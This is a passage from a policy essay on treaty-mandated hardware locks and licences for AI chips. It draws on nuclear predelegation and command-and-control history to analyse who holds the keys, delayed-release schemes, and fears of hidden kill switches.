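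An off-switch that disables the whole chip would stop these uses too. Longer licences would help, but they would also allow more training after a withdrawal. It would be better to run this work on chips that don't need licences, just as the bank in the earlier example supplied air through a ventilation hole so that it didn't depend on the vault door. A hospital could run its emergency system on unlocked chips, within the limit of 16 H100s that the draft agreement allows outside monitored sites.

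Larger services would need more chips than that, and an authoriser could not exempt all of those chips without recreating an unlocked cluster. These services could instead use chips with a fixed connection limit, which need no licence, or keep a second system on conventional computers for when the main one is down. Anyone who relied on licensed chips for urgent work would need a backup, just as hospitals need generators in case the power fails.

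## Who can release the lock in an emergency

An authoriser that wants permitted work to continue can repair a server or send licences by courier. Condition 3, that the authoriser may be unreachable or may refuse, is harder to deal with when the authoriser is dead or does not want the lock to open. American nuclear planners worried mainly about the president's death, whereas rival states with keys to each other's AI chips would have to worry mainly that the other side would refuse to unlock them.

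### Eisenhower's advance orders

On 22 May 1957 President Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in an emergency that left no time to consult him. Officials took about three years to turn this predelegation into detailed instructions, and Eisenhower helped correct the drafts. The National Security Archive's *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001) names the heads of Strategic Air Command and of the American forces in Europe and the Atlantic among the commanders with this authority. Eisenhower expected only six or seven people to read the instructions. Feaver and Geers write that up to seven senior commanders had authority to launch nuclear weapons between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

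The instructions covered only major attacks, such as a nuclear attack on the United States or a large assault on major American forces abroad, so that a border skirmish could not lead to a nuclear strike. But they did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on those forces, so if Soviet-bloc tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have answered with nuclear weapons. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or whoever was acting in his place.

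Eisenhower also worried that commanders would pass the authority to their subordinates. For example, another document from the National Security Archive records that he did not want the head of the Seventh Army in Europe to receive it without his specific approval. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, a partly censored copy of one commander's instructions, includes an order to warn bomber crews that headquarters might recall them before they reached their targets.

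These limits depended on the commanders' restraint. According to Feaver and Geers, General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Preparations for an attack were not on the list of attacks in Eisenhower's instructions.

Advance orders can also be wrong even if everyone obeys them. On 14 October 1968 President Johnson's advisers asked him to change the standing orders, code-named "Furtherance". The National Security Archive's *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (2012) explains that if the president died or disappeared during an attack, the old orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. This applied whichever of them was responsible, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental.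 Under the new orders, commanders could strike only one of the two countries, and would answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the old arrangement "dangerous", and Johnson approved the changes the next day, according to the Archive. A general who followed the old orders exactly could have destroyed a country that had not attacked, and no lock would have stopped him because the strike was authorised.

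It is unclear whether or when predelegation ended. Feaver and Geers say only that in 1976 the United States "reportedly planned" to revoke some or all of it, and that planners were still debating it as an option in the 1980s. In 1998 the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said some elements still existed.

### Why a coded lock defeats predelegation

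Predelegation cost almost nothing and avoided the serious flaws of the other ways to prepare for a president's death. By law the presidency passes to the vice-president, then to leaders of Congress and members of the cabinet. One attack could kill most of these people, and Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful would have been ready to manage a nuclear war. Command could pass down the line of officers instead, but this might produce "multiple presidents" if communications came back and then failed again. The president could not simply stay at his post either. In 1978 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory group, concluded that a president in Washington could command the forces until the attack killed him or try to escape, but not both.

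Advance authority to launch would be useless if the lock needed a code from a president who had been killed. Feaver and Geers therefore say that the commander must already have everything a launch order requires. This means the commander has it all the time. The authority Eisenhower delegated lapsed when communications returned, but a code in a general's safe would work on any day of the year, because the lock can't detect whether Washington has been destroyed. Splitting the code between two commanders would stop either from acting alone, but the death of one would then block a valid response.

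Feaver calls an arrangement *assertive control* when political leaders keep the means to release the weapons, and *delegative control* when they leave it with the people who operate them. Assertive control fails if an attack cuts off the leaders, and delegative control fails if an operator acts without authority. The same coded lock provides assertive control when only a distant headquarters has the code, and delegative control when a local commander also has it.

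Britain's *letters of last resort*, the prime minister's handwritten instructions to submarine commanders, are a form of delegative control. Feaver and Geers discuss them as a solution to the problem of how much to make public. Deterrence requires an enemy to know that somebody may retaliate, but an enemy that knows the details may find a way to prevent it. The letters' existence is public, but their contents are secret. A letter determines what the commander is authorized to do, but the crew could physically launch without it because British submarines have no lock that needs a code from outside.

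The Soviet Union's *Perimeter* system, also known as Dead Hand, was meant to ensure retaliation after an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, the leaders had to activate it in a crisis. If it then lost contact with them and sensors detected nuclear explosions, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that broadcast the order to fire. Unlike a code in a safe, Perimeter made release depend on evidence that the emergency had happened. This reduced the risk of a launch by a rogue general but added the risk of one prompted by false sensor readings.

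An AI chip has no comparable sensor. It cannot detect that a rival state has started a forbidden training run in another country, so people have to decide when an agreement has broken down.

### Keys held by rivals

Suppose two rival states agree to limit training and put dead-man's switches in all their AI chips. Somebody has to keep signing licences so that the chips can do permitted work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes an "Off Switch" with which a legitimate authority could halt dangerous AI development worldwide, and mentions the American government, the United Nations Security Council and a coalition of states as possible authorities. The United States and China both have a veto in the Security Council. Either could therefore stop all training if the Council had to vote to issue licences, or keep training going if the Council had to vote to halt it.

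X and Y could also hold the keys themselves, with or without a third keyholder:

| Keys needed to license X's chips | X wants a forbidden run | Y refuses to license X's permitted run |
|---|---|---|
| Both X's and Y's | Y can stop it | The run stops |
| Either X's or Y's | X licenses it alone | The run continues on X's licence |
| Any two of three | It goes ahead if the third keyholder agrees | It stops only if the third keyholder also refuses |

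If the chips need both states' keys, each state can block the other's permitted training as well as its forbidden training. Petrie recommends that several parties share control of the signing keys, so that a thief cannot get all he needs from one party. This protects against theft, but a party that wants the system to fail can still withhold or destroy its key. If every licence needed both keys and there were no backup, destroying one key would permanently disable both states' chips.

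Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to run a chip. No single state could then shut down another's chips, because every other licensing state would also have to refuse. But any of those states could also license its own forbidden run.

If releasing the lock requires two keys out of three, the third keyholder decides alone in a serious dispute, because X will always sign for its own run and Y will never sign.

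The earlier arithmetic for combined locks therefore does not apply, because it assumed that each lock wrongly stays shut 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A state that signs promptly for 119 months and refuses in the 120th has a failure rate of 0.8 per cent, but it can choose to refuse in the month when that does the most harm. In that month, a rule that needs both keys blocks all of the other state's chips, rather than the 2 per cent expected if failures were independent.

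Under the two-of-three rule, the chance of a wrongful block in that month is still about 2 per cent if the third keyholder is neutral and the two keys other than Y's each fail 1 per cent of the time. If the third keyholder sides with Y half the time, the chance rises to about 50 per cent. The failures that lead to a wrongful release are not independent either, because X will sign for its own forbidden run and only has to persuade, bribe or hack one other party.

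Aarne and Petrie propose a more careful arrangement for chips with programmable rules. All the main states must sign any change to the rules, and each set of rules expires after a period such as three months. If the states cannot agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones, so a single state cannot gain leverage over the others by refusing to sign. However, if there are only two states, a majority requires both, and if there are three, any two could act together against the third. They also consider letting a single state sign an extension, but that state might publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres.

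They expect major states to insist on a veto over new rules in any voting system. If passing a rule takes *k* of *n* votes, a state needs *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block it. Under a two-of-three system that is two votes, so a state with one vote has no veto. Major states may therefore reject the system that deals best with a single refusal.

Ansari writes that the power to disable chips remotely would create "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would find unacceptable. Some proposals would divide the power among several jurisdictions, but according to Ansari nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

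### Can a state accept a lock it cannot open?

The difficulty with shared locks can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. A state accepts restraint only if it can resume training should its rival cheat.
2. A lock that the state can release alone restrains it very little.
3. A lock that the state cannot release alone leaves it exposed if its rival cheats.

If all three are true, a state will reject any lock strict enough to restrain it. Aarne and Petrie describe the worst case, in which a state that has found a way around the locks on its own chips refuses to sign updates for everyone else's. It could then train models freely while its rivals' chips sit idle.

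Existing treaties give the first premise some support. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have given up nuclear weapons, lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Still, a state might accept restraint without this right if it had another way to discourage cheating, such as *reciprocal refusal*, in which X stops licensing Y's chips. If Y is using a valid licence for a forbidden run, the run ends when the licence does. If Y has broken the locks on a secret cluster, X's refusal stops Y's other locked chips but not that cluster. The threat of refusal might deter Y from cheating, but X could also use it in a trade dispute.

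Aarne and Petrie have a simple model of when cheating pays. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and winning an AI race is worth *V*. The race ends in catastrophe for both with probability *p*. If it does not, the state that cheated first wins with probability *w*. Losing is worth nothing. Cheating does not pay if:

V × (1 − p) × w < 1

With V = 1.5 and p = 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as *w* is below 0.74. With V = 2, the limit falls to 0.56. The model is crude because it assigns the same value to losing to a rival and to a catastrophe that harms everyone, though most states would probably prefer to lose. But it shows that a right to resume training helps keep the agreement stable, because the sooner the honest state can respond, the closer *w* is to one half.

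The model also supports the third premise. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement with verification alone would probably be more stable than one with binding locks, because an honest state could respond to cheating at once instead of having to unlock its own chips first. They favor the hardware, so this concession deserves some weight. But they also think locks make it harder for an agreement to collapse suddenly into a race.

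The second premise is true if a state can open its locks immediately and in secret. Even then, the locks restrict its own companies, just as a coded lock restricts a bomber crew but not the president. *Delayed release* with public notice makes the locks restrict the state too. Either state can start the release alone, but the chips stay locked for a fixed period after the notice, so neither state can use it to gain a surprise lead. Nuclear commanders could not use this remedy because a country under missile attack cannot wait weeks.

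An expiry date weakens the third premise by limiting how long a state is exposed, but only if the locks open on that date. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, chips shut down or fall back to stricter rules when their current rules expire, so a state that refused to renew them would leave its rival with stopped or restricted chips. If the locks opened instead, refusal would free both states' chips. Either way, chip owners would have a reason to tamper with the clock, slowing it if expiry would shut down their chips and speeding it up if expiry would unlock them. A known opening date also gives both states time to prepare for a race.

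A third keyholder can release an honest state's chips over its rival's objection, which also weakens the third premise. But the state is still exposed if that keyholder is slow, afraid of the rival or wrong about the facts. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a group of smaller states could act as one of the signatories. The group would have its own interest in preventing a race, but the rivals could pressure its members.

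States that make chips can also start producing chips without locks, but this would help little in an emergency. No state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and a new generation could take about four years to come into wide use. Aarne and Petrie point out that the delay would also give others time to react.

The harm from a refusal to unlock chips depends on what the chips can still do while locked. Aarne and Petrie would like locked chips to always be able to run small jobs and previously approved workloads, so that a hostile refusal would stop frontier training but not ordinary services. They expect this fallback to be too difficult for early versions.

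### A 90-day delay

Delayed release can be combined with outside keyholders. Suppose states X and Y each have a cluster of 100,000 locked chips that can perform 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days. Five other countries hold parts of a spare key, and any three of them can use it. If X or Y gives public notice, the keyholders release all locked chips in both states 90 days later.

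The five countries only have to judge whether 90 days have passed, not who has cheated. Y holds no part of the spare key, so it cannot block the release, and because the five countries have to know the date, X cannot start the 90 days in secret. A timer inside each chip would need fewer people, but the chip's owner might tamper with it or start it without telling anyone.

Suppose Y secretly gets around the locks on its cluster and starts a forbidden run on day 0. X discovers this on day 20 and gives notice at once. Y finishes on day 29. X's chips open on day 110, and if X starts immediately, it finishes its own run on day 139, 110 days after Y. The delay always equals the time X takes to detect the run plus the notice period.

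| Arrangement | X can start training | X finishes | X's delay behind Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| No locks | Day 20 | Day 49 | 20 days |
| Release 14 days after notice | Day 34 | Day 63 | 34 days |
| Release 90 days after notice | Day 110 | Day 139 | 110 days |
| Both keys needed, no other way out | When Y agrees | Unknown | No limit |

X could also stop signing Y's licences on day 20. If those licences last seven days, Y's remaining locked chips stop by day 27, but the secret cluster keeps running. If Y had instead misused valid licences, its run would stop on day 27 with about 93 per cent of the work done. A nearly finished model might be almost as useful as a finished one.

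The arrangement works better against a state that leaves openly. If Y gives notice on day 0, both states' chips open on day 90. With equal clusters, neither can finish before day 119, so Y gains no lead by leaving. If Y had twice as many chips, it would finish about two weeks earlier than X.

A long notice period also helps when X is mistaken. Detectors sometimes label permitted work as forbidden training, and if release were immediate, one false alarm could start a race. Ninety days gives inspectors time to visit the site and X time to cancel. Cancelling has to reset the count to zero. Otherwise a state could give notice early, cancel on the last day, and later release the lock with only one more day's notice. North Korea tried something like this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in March 1993, suspended its withdrawal in June with one day left, and claimed in January 2003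 that it needed only one more day.

A better version would let four of the five countries shorten the notice period to seven days if they agreed that one state had cheated. In the example, X's chips would then unlock on day 27, and X would finish 27 days after Y. If the countries could not agree, X would still get its chips back after 90 days. The worst case would be no worse than before, as long as the rivals could not pressure four countries into a false finding.

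Delayed release therefore makes the second premise false and limits the exposure in the third. Whether X would accept that limit depends on how much a 110-day lead would help Y. In Aarne and Petrie's model, with V = 1.5 and p = 0.1, the agreement survives unless such a lead gives Y more than a 74 per cent chance of winning the race. Nobody knows that probability. If AI systems soon greatly speed up AI research, a lead of three or four months could be decisive, and X would have good reason to insist on a shorter delay.

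### Fears of a hidden off-switch

Two states might agree on who holds the keys and still suspect that somebody has an extra key. Pakistan feared that American weapon locks contained a hidden off-switch, and it could not easily check because the United States keeps the design of its locks secret.

China has expressed a similar fear about AI chips. In the summer of 2025, its cyber regulator met Nvidia about "serious security issues" with the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The quoted statement includes neither the experts' names nor technical evidence. American lawmakers had proposed location checks for exported chips that year, so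 the regulator may have treated a proposal as an existing feature.

Within days, Nvidia published a denial in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia mainly argues that any built-in control is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. It notes that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar systems use its chips. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides that the owner should not be driving.

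Nvidia also has a commercial interest in this position, since foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington could switch off. The danger to hospitals and radar systems is nevertheless real, and is a reason to put locks only on chips for large data centres. But much of the post is directed at secret controls, or controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. A treaty lock would be public, and both governments would have agreed to it, though the companies that bought the chips might not have.

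The post's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the American government introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government obtain a key to read them. Nvidia says researchers found fundamental flaws and the scheme undermined users' confidence. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. That resembles the wrongful release of a lock more than a hacker seizing control of one. The example therefore supports doubts about whether a lock would hold, as well as fears about who might abuse it.

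Petrie's off-switch uses thousands of separate blocks, which partly addresses the objection about a single point of failure, but the authoriser's signing key is still one unless several parties share it. The chips also have to send random numbers out of the data centre to renew their licences, and Petrie acknowledges that an owner might suspect these numbers contain stolen data.

One reply to fears of a hidden switch is to publish the whole design so any party can audit it, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes. Aarne and Petrie warn that an audit may miss a subtle weakness, and mention long-standing suspicions that the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, weakened two encryption standards. They suggest rival states design the most sensitive parts together and make each other justify every choice. The tamper response, which can destroy a chip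 when somebody opens its enclosure, would be physically separate from the processor that handles messages, so nobody could trigger it remotely.

An open design is useful only if the factory follows it. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors test about one in 1,000 finished devices and examine the chips in some of them in great detail. If inspectors examined the whole sample this closely and recognised any alteration they saw, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips. The chance is over 99 per cent if 5,000 chips are altered, but only about 10 per cent if 100 are. This is a good defence against a hidden off-switch, because a saboteur would have to alter thousands of chips to cripple a large cluster. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, inspectors would examine about 100. Destroying all 100 would cost about $3 million at the earlier price of roughly $31,000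 a chip.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each side build its own guarantee processor, with both processors checking everything that passes through the device. If the processors' outputs differ, the device locks. Neither side could secretly use its processor to approve a forbidden run or send out data, because the other processor's output would not match. But either side could lock the device by making its own processor produce a wrong output.

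Even perfect inspection protects the chips' holder only from a hidden off-switch. A treaty lock that needs a rival's licence also lets the rival turn the chips off by withholding the licence, and both states can see this in the published design. A release rule, such as a spare key that opens the chips after 90 days, protects the holder from that kind of shutdown.
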